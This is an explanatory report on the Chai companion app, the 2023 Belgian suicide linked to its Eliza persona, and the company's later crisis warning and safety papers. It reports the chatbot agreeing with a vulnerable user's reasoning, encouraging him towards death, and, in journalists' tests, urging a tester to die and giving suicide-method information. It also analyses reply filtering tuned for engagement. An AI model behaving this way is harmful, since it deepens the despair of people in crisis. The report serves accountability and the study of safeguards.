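# Chai Research's response and safeguards after the 2023 Belgian suicide

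## The Chai app and the death in Belgium, up to March 2023

Chai is a smartphone app, made by the start-up Chai Research in Palo Alto, California, that lets users exchange messages with chatbots playing friends, partners, mentors or fictional characters. On 28 March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported, in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza*, that a man in his thirties had killed himself after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, one of the app's characters. His widow believed that he would still be alive without those conversations. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2023), who had predicted such a case the year before, called it the first report of a suicide arguably involving a chatbot. In March 2023 Chai Research added a crisis warning with a helpline link, meant to appear when a user mentioned suicide.

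### The app in early 2023

William Beauchamp, the founder and chief executive, began building a prototype in Cambridge, England, in 2020, and the company moved to Palo Alto two years later, according to *Chai AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki. When the Belgian case broke, the company had only a handful of employees, according to De Standaard's *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* (2023). Beauchamp's co-founder Thomas Rialan told the newspaper that they were a very small team.

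Sources disagree on how many people used the app. Beauchamp told Vice that it had 5 million users (*'He Would Still Be Here'*, 2023). That figure may count everyone who had ever signed up, but Vice did not specify. In a press release of 13 March, Chai Research (2023) claimed more than 100,000 daily users and 500 million messages a month. The company's researchers wrote in the same month of "millions" of daily users, which does not fit the press release. Counts of conversations are firmer. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, a Chai Research paper by Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), reports 531,044 conversations on a single day in October 2022. Later in 2023, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues put the typical day at 2 million in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*.

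Each of those conversations was with a persona, a chatbot character with its own name and description. The company made some personas, and users made many. According to Lu and colleagues, a user made one by picking keywords such as "bubbly" or "intelligent", adding a picture and a name, and publishing the result for others to talk to. The user could also write the persona's opening message and give it facts to retain. Vice found personas such as "your goth friend", "possessive girlfriend" and "rockstar boyfriend". Eliza was the default, but searching for that name also brought up several user-made personas with different personalities. (Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from 1966, is a different program.) A persona was only a set of instructions placed in front of a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives.

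Chai Research marketed the app for companionship and entertainment, not as a mental health product. In the company's press release, two weeks before the La Libre report, Beauchamp said that other bots refuse some questions while "Chai's chatbots have no topic limitations". Users got 70 free messages a day and, according to De Standaard, constant prompts to pay €14 a month for more. The app was nominally for people aged 17 and over. A consumer complaint to the Belgian economy ministry, *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023), objected that minors of any age could use it without parental consent, and that the company presented as "friends" programs that people could form a real emotional bond with.

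### From GPT-J to an engaging chatbot

The underlying model, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). EleutherAI, which *Companionship without privacy* describes as a non-profit collective of AI researchers, had published it for others to build on. The model's information page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *GPT-J 6B*, rules out deployment "without fine-tuning, supervision, and/or moderation" and warns that the model may generate harmful or offensive text.

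Chai Research used a fine-tuned version of the model, meaning one trained further to change its behavior, in this case to make it more entertaining. Irvine and colleagues report that training on ordinary dialogue produced bland replies, while training on novels and other literature produced captivating ones. They link to lit-6B, which was trained on light novels, erotica and annotated literature, according to PromptLayer's *lit-6B*. This step trained the model to continue a scene in character, but nothing in it prepared the model to respond to a user in distress.

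The next step used feedback from users. Human raters are slow and expensive, so Irvine and colleagues took their labels from what people did in the app. They had 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot. In the simplest scheme a reply counted as engaging (y = 1) if the user wrote again afterwards, and as not engaging (y = 0) if the conversation stopped there. A second scheme marked a reply down if the user pressed the button that asks for a different one. A third used star ratings. On these labels they trained a separate, much smaller model, the reward model, to estimate

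R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, h),

the probability that a candidate reply r, following the conversation h, would turn out to be engaging.

The reward model then filtered the chatbot's replies. At each turn the chatbot generated four candidates, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest. Beauchamp and Rialan told Vice that they had applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a term that normally means retraining the chatbot itself to earn higher scores. The method in the paper left the chatbot's parameters unchanged, and Irvine and colleagues present it as a first step toward such retraining.

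They tested the filter on live users, giving some groups the chatbot with a reward model and others the chatbot without one. In a thirty-day trial, they compared three versions on new users. Retention here means the share of users still using the chatbot on day 30.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
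| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Training the reward model on more data considerably increased its effect. With 12 million examples, it lengthened conversations by about 51%, and the paper's summary gives gains of up to 70%. The paper was released as an unfinished draft, with an X in place of some numbers, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The direction of the effect is clear, though, because every version in the table lengthened conversations and brought more users back.

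The filter favoured replies after which similar users in similar conversations had tended to keep writing. That is partly a measure of quality, since people abandon dull or incoherent bots and could use the retry button to reject a reply they disliked. But the label did not record whether a reply was true, or whether it left the user better or worse off. A consoling reply and an alarming one got the same label if the user answered both, and a reply that persuaded someone to stop chatting and call a helpline would have counted as a failure. Such a reward could plausibly encourage flattery, because people like to hear agreement, but Irvine and colleagues did not measure agreement. They also do not say which version of the model was behind Eliza in the winter of 2022–23.

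The company's main measure of success also left out its most absorbed users. Half of the conversations on that October day had ten messages or fewer, while 0.1%, about 530, had more than 5,000. Because a few very long conversations make an average unstable, Irvine and colleagues calculated theirs only from conversations of up to 100 messages. This method is statistically sound, but it would almost certainly exclude an exchange lasting six weeks.

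Rialan told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI, the maker of GPT-J, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work.

### "Pierre" and Eliza

La Libre called the man Pierre and his widow Claire to protect their two young children. Nearly everything known about him comes from a two-hour interview with Claire and her parents, and from his conversations with Eliza. The family found the conversations on his computer and phone after his death, and the newspaper read them.

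Pierre was a health researcher who had started a doctorate but set it aside after a disappointing publication. About two years before his death, he began to read about climate change, which became, in Claire's word, an obsession. He withdrew from his family. He stopped believing that people could solve the problem and placed his hopes in technology and artificial intelligence. He also became very religious. A year before his death, well before he found the app, he had a crisis serious enough that Claire urged him to go to an emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty there saw no reason to keep him or prescribe treatment. He occasionally saw another psychiatrist. De Standaard mentions a history of psychological difficulties.

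Pierre began talking to Eliza six weeks before he died and was soon doing so every morning and evening. Claire compared it to a drug. The early exchanges were about overpopulation and the limits of economic growth. Journalists at La Libre were struck that the replies almost always went along with his reasoning and never contradicted him. The replies also grew stranger. When he worried about his wife and children, he received the reply that they were dead. In other replies he read that he seemed to love Eliza more than Claire, and that he and Eliza would live "as one person, in paradise". At some point Pierre raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet and save humanity.

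In the last exchange, which the newspaper printed, a message from Eliza asked why he had not died sooner if he wanted to die. He answered that he had probably not been ready. Further messages asked about earlier suicidal thoughts and whether he still wanted to join Eliza, and he said he did. He asked for a hug, Eliza replied yes, and the conversation ended. None of the messages in the exchange directed him to help.

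Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches at Vlerick Business School, had put the family in touch with the newspaper. She told Lovens (2023), in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, that some of Eliza's replies were so colloquial that somebody must have been amusing themselves at Pierre's expense. She granted that the people who built personas could not type replies live, and thought they had fed in extracts of human dialogue instead. This is speculation, and the known facts hardly require it, because a model trained on novels and filtered for engagement would write colloquially, and even jealously, without anyone intending harm. Her observation that the exchange simply carried on after the word suicide came up is harder to dismiss. She said the chatbot should have stopped or warned him as soon as the word appeared.

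### The dispute over cause

Claire told La Libre she was convinced that "without Eliza, he would still be here." According to the newspaper, the psychiatrist who had seen Pierre from time to time felt the same. Their view carries weight because they knew him and Claire had access to the conversations, but it remains their judgement.

Other journalists had known of the case for weeks without reporting it. In *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?*, Tim Verheyden (2023) explains why the Flemish broadcaster VRT did not take part in the interview with the widow. Its reporters had asked beforehand whether Pierre had psychological problems before he found Eliza, whether he might have had a psychosis and whether he was taking medication. The family's intermediary rejected the questions as intrusive. Verheyden added that La Libre had published only a very small part of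 six weeks of conversation, and that the excerpt showed at most that the chatbot did not stop Pierre.

Vice made a stronger charge. Citing the widow and the chat logs, it reported that the chatbot had encouraged Pierre to kill himself. The printed excerpts fall somewhere between the two charges. They contain no outright instruction to die, but the chatbot's question about why he had not acted sooner, and the talk of joining Eliza that followed, go well beyond a failure to intervene.

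Marcus thought that nobody could settle whether the chatbot caused the death, because such deaths usually have several causes and the man was clearly vulnerable already. He thought the chatbot may have contributed, and that no competent therapist would have conducted that last exchange. Dohnány and colleagues later proposed a way this could happen in *Nature Mental Health*. They suggest that a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable person's own biases can reinforce each other, so that harmful beliefs harden while the person grows more attached to the chatbot and more cut off from other people. La Libre's account of Pierre's six weeks with the chatbot closely fits this pattern. The fit does not establish what would have happened without the app, particularly because his isolation and despair had begun long before he opened it.

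No court or inquiry is known to have ruled on the cause of the death. Dewitte and De Ketelaere filed *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (2023) with the Belgian Data Protection Authority on 15 April 2023, and the consumer complaint to the economy ministry followed on 3 June. The Washington Post reported in *AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide* (2024) that a complaint from Pierre Dewitte, a researcher at KU Leuven, prompted the Belgian authorities to open an investigation into Chai Research in July 2024. There is no public record of the investigation's outcome.

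### The government's reaction

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, had spoken with the family the week before the story appeared. He called the death "a grave precedent that must be taken very seriously" (translated in Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*) and said the first task was to identify who was responsible. He argued that using an algorithm did not release content publishers from their own duties. Some of the public discussion was about the wrong product. Michel spoke of the dangers of ChatGPT, and the headline of The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) made the same mistake, although the article correctly named GPT-J.

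The European Union had been working for two years on its AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. Michel set up a working group to propose changes to the draft. He wanted a higher risk level for certain applications, according to La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023). De Ketelaere told Lovens that chatbots belonged in the "high risk" or "unacceptable" category, and that the draft at the time treated their risk as acceptable.

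## What Chai said and the warning it added, March and April 2023

Before La Libre published its report on Tuesday 28 March 2023, another Belgian newspaper, De Standaard, had tested the Chai app and written to the company about the result. Its article *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) describes the test and the replies from Thomas Rialan, the company's co-founder. Those replies are the earliest known response from Chai Research to a complaint about suicide on its app.

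### The "Shirley" test

The reporters created a chatbot persona called Shirley, and one of them posed as a depressed person and told it about negative feelings. After a few replies that tried to cheer the tester up, the chatbot suggested quitting work. When the tester said this would not help, it suggested becoming a criminal. The tester went along with the idea and asked for specifics, and the chatbot proposed killing someone, perhaps the tester's parents, or "even better yourself". When the tester asked whether it really meant suicide, it replied, "If you want to die, go ahead."

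No alert appeared in this conversation or in earlier ones where the reporters had brought up suicide. They pointed out that most social networks would have suggested contacting a specialised service. The app did have a filter for sexually explicit content, which users could turn off, so Chai Research already had some way of recognising one kind of text and acting on it. The reporters saw no sign of anything similar for suicide.

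One conversation cannot show how often the app produced such replies, and a second might have gone differently because language models usually generate text partly at random. De Standaard does not give the description it wrote for Shirley, which would have influenced the answers, and the tester encouraged the turn towards crime by saying it sounded good. The missing alert is better evidence, because the reporters raised the subject more than once and never saw one.

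Around Friday 24 March, De Standaard sent Rialan a screenshot of a chatbot urging the tester to die. He answered that the bots were meant to be friends and that "the intent was never to harm people". He added that his team was very small and was working hard to make the app safe for everyone. The newspaper's quotes from this first reply don't mention any existing or planned warning.

### The announcements of 27 to 30 March

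A few days later Rialan sent back a screenshot of his own. According to De Standaard, it was meant to prove that Chai's chatbots had been showing a warning since Monday, 27 March, whenever suicide came up. The newspaper did not report trying Shirley again, so the starting date is the company's own claim.

On 28 March La Libre published a separate article about the founder's reaction to its investigation, alongside its interview with the widow. According to Belga News Agency's summary, the founder told the newspaper that the team was "working to improve the safety of the AI" and that people who expressed suicidal thoughts now received a message directing them to prevention services. Belga did not name the founder, but the description fits William Beauchamp, the chief executive.

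Beauchamp spoke at more length to Vice. AlterNet's *Widow says AI chatbot encouraged husband to commit suicide* (2023) dates the Vice article to 30 March. Beauchamp said the team had "worked around the clock" to build the feature from "the second we heard about this". In a joint statement to Insider and The Times, Beauchamp and Rialan described a rollout to all users and said their small team had needed a few days.

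These statements leave some doubt about when the warning reached everybody, and none gives a completion date. Rialan's screenshot gives 27 March as the start, and Belga's summary, a day later, describes the warning in the present tense. Beauchamp mixed his tenses when he told Vice that "now" when anyone discussed something unsafe "we're gonna be serving a helpful text". The simplest explanation is a staged release, which began on Monday 27 March and reached the remaining users over the following days. Software companies often release features this way. If that is what happened, some users still had no warning when La Libre's story came out.

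### What "the second we heard" can mean

Pierre died some weeks before the La Libre report. VRT journalists were among those who knew about the case early, and they asked the family's intermediary about the company, as Tim Verheyden wrote in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit*. But Verheyden does not say that anyone contacted Chai Research itself, and there is no evidence that its founders knew of the death before the report.

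The first contact with a known date is De Standaard's screenshot, around 24 March. La Libre must also have reached the founder by the 28th, when it published his reaction. If Beauchamp learned of the death from either newspaper in those few days, his account fits the dates. The team would have built the feature over a weekend and switched it on by Monday, which also fits the "few days" in the joint statement.

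The work on the warning may instead have started because of a screenshot alone. De Standaard says that it sent Rialan a picture of a harmful conversation, but not whether it told him that a man had died. Beauchamp's own word to Vice was "this", and Vice added "suicide" in brackets to explain it. The dates don't show which explanation is right, and both involve a quick response to a reporter's message. Either way, the work began before the story was public, so the company was not simply reacting to bad headlines, although it may well have expected them.

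The speed also counts against the company in one respect. A handful of people built the warning in days, so technical difficulty does not explain why the app had gone without one. With so many conversations a day, some users would inevitably have been in distress, and Beauchamp's claim about how fast the company acted once it heard of a particular case does not explain why it waited for one.

### Rialan's remark about EleutherAI

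Rialan's comment to Vice about responsibility was more candid than most corporate statements after a death. He said that it would not be accurate to blame the model, which Chai got from an outside supplier, EleutherAI, because the tuning that made the chatbot emotional and engaging was "the result of our efforts".

That is a limited admission about design. Rialan did not say that the tuning had caused Pierre's death or that the company was legally liable for it. He arguably judged GPT-J too favorably, given the warnings on its information page, but Chai Research was responsible for deciding whether to release a model to the public and with what protection.

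Some later coverage turned Rialan's acceptance of responsibility for how the chatbot behaved into a denial that it was at fault. On 1 April, Uson (2023), in *Man commits suicide after talking with AI Chatbot, says widow*, reported Rialan as saying that "it wouldn't be accurate" to blame "the AI model" for the death. The quoted words are genuine, but the paraphrase omits EleutherAI's name and the second half of the sentence, so a reader would take "the AI model" to mean the chatbot that Pierre had talked to.

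The Deep Dive's *Popular AI Chatbot Convinces Man to Commit Suicide Over Climate Change Worries* departed further from the original. It attributed the denial to Beauchamp and added a reason he had not given, that Eliza already had a crisis-intervention module. According to the company, the team built that feature after hearing of the case. The Deep Dive then wrote that the chatbot had bypassed these protections and offered Pierre ways to die, but the exchange that La Libre printed contains no such list. One of The Deep Dive's two credited sources is Motherboard, Vice's technology section, which had drawn replies of that kind from the app in its own test. Most likely, replies from that test were mistakenly included in the account of Pierre's conversation.

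Other outlets confused the companies. ThePrint described EleutherAI as the founder of the chatbot and credited it with Chai Research's promise to improve safety. The Brussels Times first named OpenAI as the developer of the technology, then corrected this on 29 March.

### Users who love their chatbots

Beauchamp told Vice that with millions of users, "you see the entire spectrum of human behavior". He said some users asked to marry the AI and others said how much they loved it, "and then it's a tragedy if you hear people experiencing something bad". He said the company aimed to minimise harm while maximising what people got from "this model that they can love".

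The argument from numbers is partly right, because any service with a very large audience will have users in crisis, including many whose troubles began elsewhere, as Pierre's had. But Beauchamp presented strong attachment as something that users brought to the app, whereas Rialan said in the same article that the company had deliberately made the chatbot more emotional and engaging. If Rialan was right, the company was at least partly responsible for the attachment. Beauchamp also seemed to regard the attachment as a success. He did not suggest that the company would try to reduce it, and the new warning was not designed to do so.

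### How the warning worked

Nobody outside the company published a technical description of the crisis warning in those weeks. The accounts the founders gave journalists differ on what triggered the warning.

| Account | What set off the warning | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| Founder to La Libre, as reported by Belga News Agency | The user expressed suicidal thoughts | A message pointing to suicide prevention services |
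| Rialan to De Standaard | Someone mentioned suicide | A call to contact an aid organisation |
| Beauchamp to Vice | Anyone discussed something "that could be not safe" | "A helpful text" underneath |

The founder gave the warning's wording in a statement to La Libre, quoted in The Markup's *In AI We (Don’t) Trust* (2023): "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help."

The three triggers in the table would behave differently. The narrowest, a search for particular words, is easy to build but misses anyone who describes despair in other terms. Recognising suicidal thoughts however a user phrases them requires a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, or something comparable. "Not safe" is broader still and could cover violence or drugs. The image Beauchamp sent to Vice does not show which trigger the company used. In it, a user asks a persona called Emiko, "what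 do you think of suicide?" A search for the word "suicide" would have caught this question. The user is also asking for an opinion and gives no sign of being in danger.

Pierre's last exchange would have been harder to detect. In the part that La Libre printed, the references to dying and to suicide are all in Eliza's messages. Pierre's answers are short, and most look harmless out of context. A program that checked only the user's messages, one at a time, could have missed the entire exchange. It would have needed to check the chatbot's messages too, or take the earlier conversation into account. The warning might still have appeared sooner, because according to Belga he had told the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts. Nobody can know whether a line of text would have made any difference to him after weeks of growing attachment to Eliza.

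Where the warning appeared mattered as much as what triggered it. Beauchamp said that the text would go "underneath", and his image shows a suicide hotline along with Emiko's answer, "It's pretty bad if you ask me". Nothing in his description suggests that the warning blocked or rewrote the chatbot's reply. The reply and the hotline are consistent in this example, but a design like this could also have placed a helpline under "If you want to die, go ahead". A person in crisis would then have seen two contradictory messages, one of them from a character they might trust or love. Mieke De Ketelaere had called for either stopping the chat or warning the user in her interview with Lovens, and Chai Research chose the warning.

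Beauchamp said that the text would appear "in the exact same way that Twitter or Instagram does". This is a reasonable description of the format, and De Standaard had applied the same standard when it found no alert. Beauchamp was also conceding that such notices were already familiar elsewhere. The comparison is weaker as a defence of the design, because other people write most of the posts on a social network, while Chai's own model wrote the reply above the notice. Chai Research could have changed or withheld that reply before the user saw it.

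### What the company did not disclose

None of these statements specifies what rule triggered the warning or whether it applied to the user's messages, the chatbot's or both. They also do not mention languages, although the app had users in Belgium, which has three official languages. The founders did not say how the app chose which helpline to show. Helplines are national, so an American hotline would be of little use to a Belgian user. Belga ended its article with two Belgian services and an international directory, while Uson, writing for readers in the Philippines, listed Philippine numbers.

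Chai Research published no figures with the announcement on how often the warning failed to appear for someone in danger, or how often it appeared under a harmless remark. The first error is far more serious, which is a good reason to set the trigger broadly and accept some false alarms, but too many false alarms could teach users to ignore the warning. Without figures, outsiders could not tell how the company had balanced the two errors, or whether it had measured them at all.

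The consumer complaint of 3 June, *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp*, objected that there appeared to be no documentation of the company's data, algorithms or decision processes. This was somewhat too sweeping, since Chai Research had published a paper on its engagement training in March, although that paper predated the warning and so could not have explained it. The complaint also called the company's safety measures insufficient, but it did not mention the warning, which had launched more than two months earlier.

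The founder's promise to La Libre to improve "the safety of the AI" could have meant retraining the model, filtering its replies or just adding the warning underneath them. The founders described only the warning as finished. Vice still got harmful replies when it tested the app for the article in which Beauchamp announced the feature.

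## How well the safeguards worked in 2023: journalists' tests and Chai's own measurements

After Chai Research announced its crisis warning, Vice and Insider each tried the Chai app and got harmful replies about suicide. The company reported progress in two safety papers of its own, published in April and June 2023. These results contradict each other less than they first appear to, because the journalists looked at a handful of conversations while the company averaged over millions.

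### The Vice and Insider tests

Reporters at Motherboard, Vice's technology section, explicitly asked a chatbot on the app to help the user die by suicide, and it gave them information about methods. The article appeared on 30 March, three days after the date Rialan gave for the start of the warning. Its account of the test is slightly inconsistent, with "very little prompting" in the second paragraph and an explicit request in a later one. One direct question was probably enough.

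Landymore reports in *Widow Says Man Died by Suicide After Talking to AI Chatbot* that in Vice's test, the Eliza persona gave the harmful information along with a plea to the user not to die. Both are plausible continuations of the user's question, and nothing in the app removed the harmful information. Vice did not report whether the crisis warning appeared, so the result is evidence only about the chatbot's replies.

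In two tests published on 4 April, Insider saw the warning on about one in three of its prompts about suicide. Eliza encouraged the tester towards suicide, and a second persona also answered badly, which makes it less likely that the cause was one badly written character.

These were small tests, and neither outlet published full transcripts, so readers can't see what led up to the worst replies or how many harmless ones surrounded them. De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues argue in *Chatbots and Mental Health* that nobody can predict how conversations with such chatbots will unfold. A few conversations can show that a harmful reply was possible, but they give only a rough idea of how common it was. The one-in-three figure is just as uncertain. If it came from three warnings in nine prompts, for example, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 70%.

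The prompts were also explicit, and many people in crisis are not, which limits what the tests show about subtler conversations. This hardly excuses the app, because Vice's direct request for help to die did not stop the chatbot, and such a request is about the easiest case for any safeguard to recognise.

An unfinished rollout is a better explanation, at least for Vice's result, since its reporters may have used an account that did not yet have the new feature. It explains Insider's result less well. If Chai Research turned the warning on account by account, a tester should have seen it on every prompt or on none. Insider saw it on only some, which suggests that the feature was running but missed most of the prompts, unless Insider's two tests used different accounts or one took place before the warning was turned on and the other after.

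### A missing warning and an unchanged reply

The tests exposed two separate faults. The warning often failed to appear, and the chatbot's reply could be dangerous whether it appeared or not.

A simple calculation illustrates the first fault. If each prompt about suicide had an independent one-in-three chance of triggering the warning, the probability of seeing no warning would be (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%, after three prompts and about 13% after five. On this assumption, most people who kept raising the subject would see a helpline fairly soon.

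The independence is only an assumption, though, and probably a generous one. If the trigger was a search for particular words, a phrasing that failed once would fail every time. In a later test of another companion system, reported in *SLIP & ETHICS* (2026), keyword detection caught 40% of the suicidal ideation expressed by one simulated user in crisis, while a method that relied on the model's prompt caught all of it. One simulated user on a different system can't explain Insider's figure, but a word search could plausibly produce a rate of roughly that size.

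Fixing the trigger for the warning would not have changed the chatbot's unsafe reply, since by Beauchamp's account the warning only appeared underneath it. A safe reply without a helpline would arguably have protected the user better than an unsafe reply with one.

Changing the reply requires a different kind of safeguard. A company can fine-tune the model to make harmful replies less likely. It can also screen the model's replies before the user sees them (an output check) or screen the user's messages (a prompt check), then reroute flagged messages to a different model trained to answer them safely. All of these can fail too, and even an intervention that works may not last. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a simulated conversation with a companion chatbot in which a content filter intervened, but the conversation then continued and the user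 never received a crisis resource.

### The April paper on moderation

Chai Research had already been working on the first of these options, fine-tuning. In April 2023 it published *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, by the same four researchers, including Beauchamp, who wrote the June safety framework. Some users had complained that moderation limited the technology and their freedom of expression, and the paper examines whether a safer chatbot would drive people away. This was a commercial concern for the company, whose chief executive had advertised chatbots with "no topic limitations" in March.

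The researchers fine-tuned the model to give safer responses, using an OpenAI moderation tool to separate acceptable text from unacceptable text. They compared five models on the live app, measuring how safe each model's replies were and how many users were still using it after 30 days. Some moderation increased retention, but what they called "heavy handed" moderation reduced it. They concluded that the company could make its chatbots safer without losing users if it defined safety appropriately.

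In defining safety, the paper lists the filter's categories but leaves out self-harm, the central issue in the Belgian case. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) had announced that the OpenAI tool detected text that was sexual, hateful or violent, or that promoted self-harm. The researchers may have used the whole tool and shortened the list, but the paper gives no reason to think that they trained the model on what to write to a suicidal user.

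The safety scores did not cover it either. They came from *Detoxify*, a free classifier that Hanu trained on Wikipedia comments. It has six labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. A reply that gently encouraged someone to die might contain none of these. The classifier also reacts strongly to single words. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, its makers showed that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scored 99.7% for toxicity, but only 0.05% without "stupid".

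Hanu reproduces the instructions given to the people who labelled comments for these classifiers. They define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". This makes the paper's main result less surprising, since a model that produces fewer such remarks should, other things being equal, keep more users. The danger in Pierre's conversations was nearly the reverse, because Eliza's replies were affectionate and he kept coming back. Higher retention is a good sign if the risk is that a chatbot insults people, but it is ambiguous if the risk is that a vulnerable person can't leave.

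The experiment also began too early to be a response to the death. The researchers submitted the paper on 18 April, so anyone they had followed for 30 days must have joined by 19 March, nine days before La Libre's report. The company deserves some credit for evidently studying moderation before there was any public pressure to do so. The experiment compared models with one another, so its retention figures don't show how well the crisis warning worked.

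### The safety framework of June 2023

The second paper, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, is the fullest account of its safeguards that the company published that year. It mentions neither the death in Belgium nor the crisis warning, although Beauchamp is one of its four authors and had spoken to journalists about both less than three months earlier. Lu and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that a badly designed chatbot might harm a user's well-being. They group the company's measures under three headings: content safeguarding, stability and robustness, and operational transparency and traceability.

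Most of the safeguards fall under the first heading. Before a new persona went live, the company fed it thousands of logged conversations and sampled its replies. A safety classifier then checked those replies, and the company discarded any persona that the classifier flagged as not safe enough. A second classifier blocked unsafe pictures that users uploaded for their personas. Every persona ran on the base model, which the company had trained towards safe responses using the method in the April paper.

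Screening a persona by its replies is sensible because a user can write an innocent description for a character that behaves badly, and a check of the description alone would miss this. Its value for preventing suicide depends on details that the paper leaves out, such as which classifier the company used, whether it recognised encouragement of self-harm and how many personas it rejected. The choice of logged conversations also matters. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that only 0.04% of prompts sampled from OpenAI's traffic included self-harm. If Chai's conversations were similar, 5,000 chosen at random would include about two on the subject. The company could have solved this by picking conversations with people in distress, but Lu and colleagues don't mention doing so.

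The screening also took place before users could talk to a persona. Lu and colleagues describe no check on individual prompts or outputs during a conversation. A persona that behaved well in the samples could still drift, over several weeks with one person, into the kind of exchange Pierre had.

Under the second heading, the company frequently retrained its model on recent conversations from different parts of the world and updated its reward model using users' ratings and suggested replies. This keeps a chatbot current with how people write, but it has a weakness as a safety measure, because users in a crisis may reward replies that go along with them.

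Logging, the main measure under the third heading, works after the fact. The company stored every conversation on a private server so that when a user flagged a reply, staff could read everything that had led up to it. Staff also reviewed conversations periodically. If the logging already worked this way in the winter of 2022–23, Chai Research would have had a complete record of Pierre's six weeks with Eliza. But staff would have needed a reason to look at it, and a user who loves a chatbot is unlikely to report it.

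Staff also could not have found such cases by reading through the conversations. A typical day had 2 million conversations averaging 500 words each, or a billion words in total. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 67,000 hours, far more than a handful of employees could manage.

### The unsafe-word score

To find out whether all this had made the app safer, Lu and colleagues needed a number. They admit that safety is hard to reduce to a single metric and offer theirs as a proxy. They compiled a dictionary V of words that are "not safe for work", in the categories of hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Here, unlike in the April paper's list, self-harm is included. The score for a given day is

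s = (1/N) × Σ 1(wₙ ∈ V),

where N is the number of words in all the day's conversations, and the term 1(wₙ ∈ V) equals 1 if the nth word is in the dictionary and 0 if it is not. In other words, s is the share of all words that appear on the list, and a lower score counts as safer.

The score takes little computing power to calculate over a billion words, anyone with the list would get the same answer, and it would reflect a large change in how sexual or violent the app's conversations were. But it is close to useless for tracking conversations about suicide, as a few hypothetical cases for a typical day show. The cases assume that the total number of words stays the same.

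| What changes in a day's conversations | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 more dangerous replies, each with one listed word | +0.000001 |
| 1,000 more dangerous replies with no listed word | 0 |
| 10,000 more good crisis replies, each with two listed words | +0.00002 |
| 20,000 conversations with five fewer sexual words each | −0.0001 |

In the first case, a thousand people receive a dangerous reply and the score rises by one millionth. A modest decline in sexual language, affecting 1% of conversations, would lower it by a hundred times as much. In the third case, 10,000 good replies raise the score twenty times as much as 1,000 dangerous ones, because a good reply to someone in crisis will often name suicide or self-harm directly. The score also covers whole conversations, which presumably include the user's side, so it would worsen if more people confided that they were suicidal.

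The second case is the most troubling, because a chatbot can encourage someone to die without using any ugly words. Eliza's line about living together "as one person, in paradise", reported by La Libre, probably contains nothing that such a dictionary would list. A more recent example comes from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, in which a language model played people in crisis and real companion chatbots answered. One chatbot, playing a friend, described a widow's preparations for suicide as "loving", "practical" and "beautiful", none of which would be on a list of unsafe words.

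Lu and colleagues say that OpenAI's moderation tool inspired their score, but they borrowed only its categories. Their score counts words, while OpenAI's tool is a classifier that assesses a passage as a whole. When Markov and colleagues wrote artificial examples to train it on self-harm, they told the text generator in their sample instructions to avoid the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier would learn to recognise the subject without it. They also warned that meaning depends on context, and that a threat may be acceptable in fiction. A word count can't take that context into account, which is a problem for an app full of fictional characters.

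The June paper's one other piece of evidence is a reading of randomly sampled conversations. Lu and colleagues say it showed that the latest chatbots adhered well to modern safety standards, but they don't report how many conversations they read. At OpenAI's rate of 0.04%, a random sample of 500 would have about an 82% chance of containing nothing about self-harm. Markov and colleagues had met the same problem when they audited their own labels. They found that harmful text is so rare that a random check can show almost perfect accuracy while revealing little about the cases that matter. They therefore picked out examples likely to be harmful and measured their performance on those, one category at a time.

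A useful test of a suicide safeguard would count how often it missed messages from people in crisis and how often it reacted to harmless ones. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports both. Its classifier made 82 false alarms and 43 misses when sorting 898 examples by type of crisis. Both counts are needed because messages about self-harm are rare, so even a filter that misses few of them can raise mostly false alarms. If 0.04% of messages concerned self-harm, a filter that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 25 false alarms for every real case. That is tolerable if the filter only adds a line of text with a helpline, but more of a nuisance if it blocks a reply. Chai Research could have tested its crisis warning this way in an afternoon, with a few hundred written prompts, but neither of its 2023 papers contains such a test.

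Lu and colleagues plot their score from the platform's launch on 5 May 2022 and report significant improvements after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023. They believe, on this basis, that "our model is safe to be deployed in real-world settings". The drops in the score may well be real. If so, conversations contained proportionally fewer listed words after each update, and people who disliked crude or explicit replies probably enjoyed them more.

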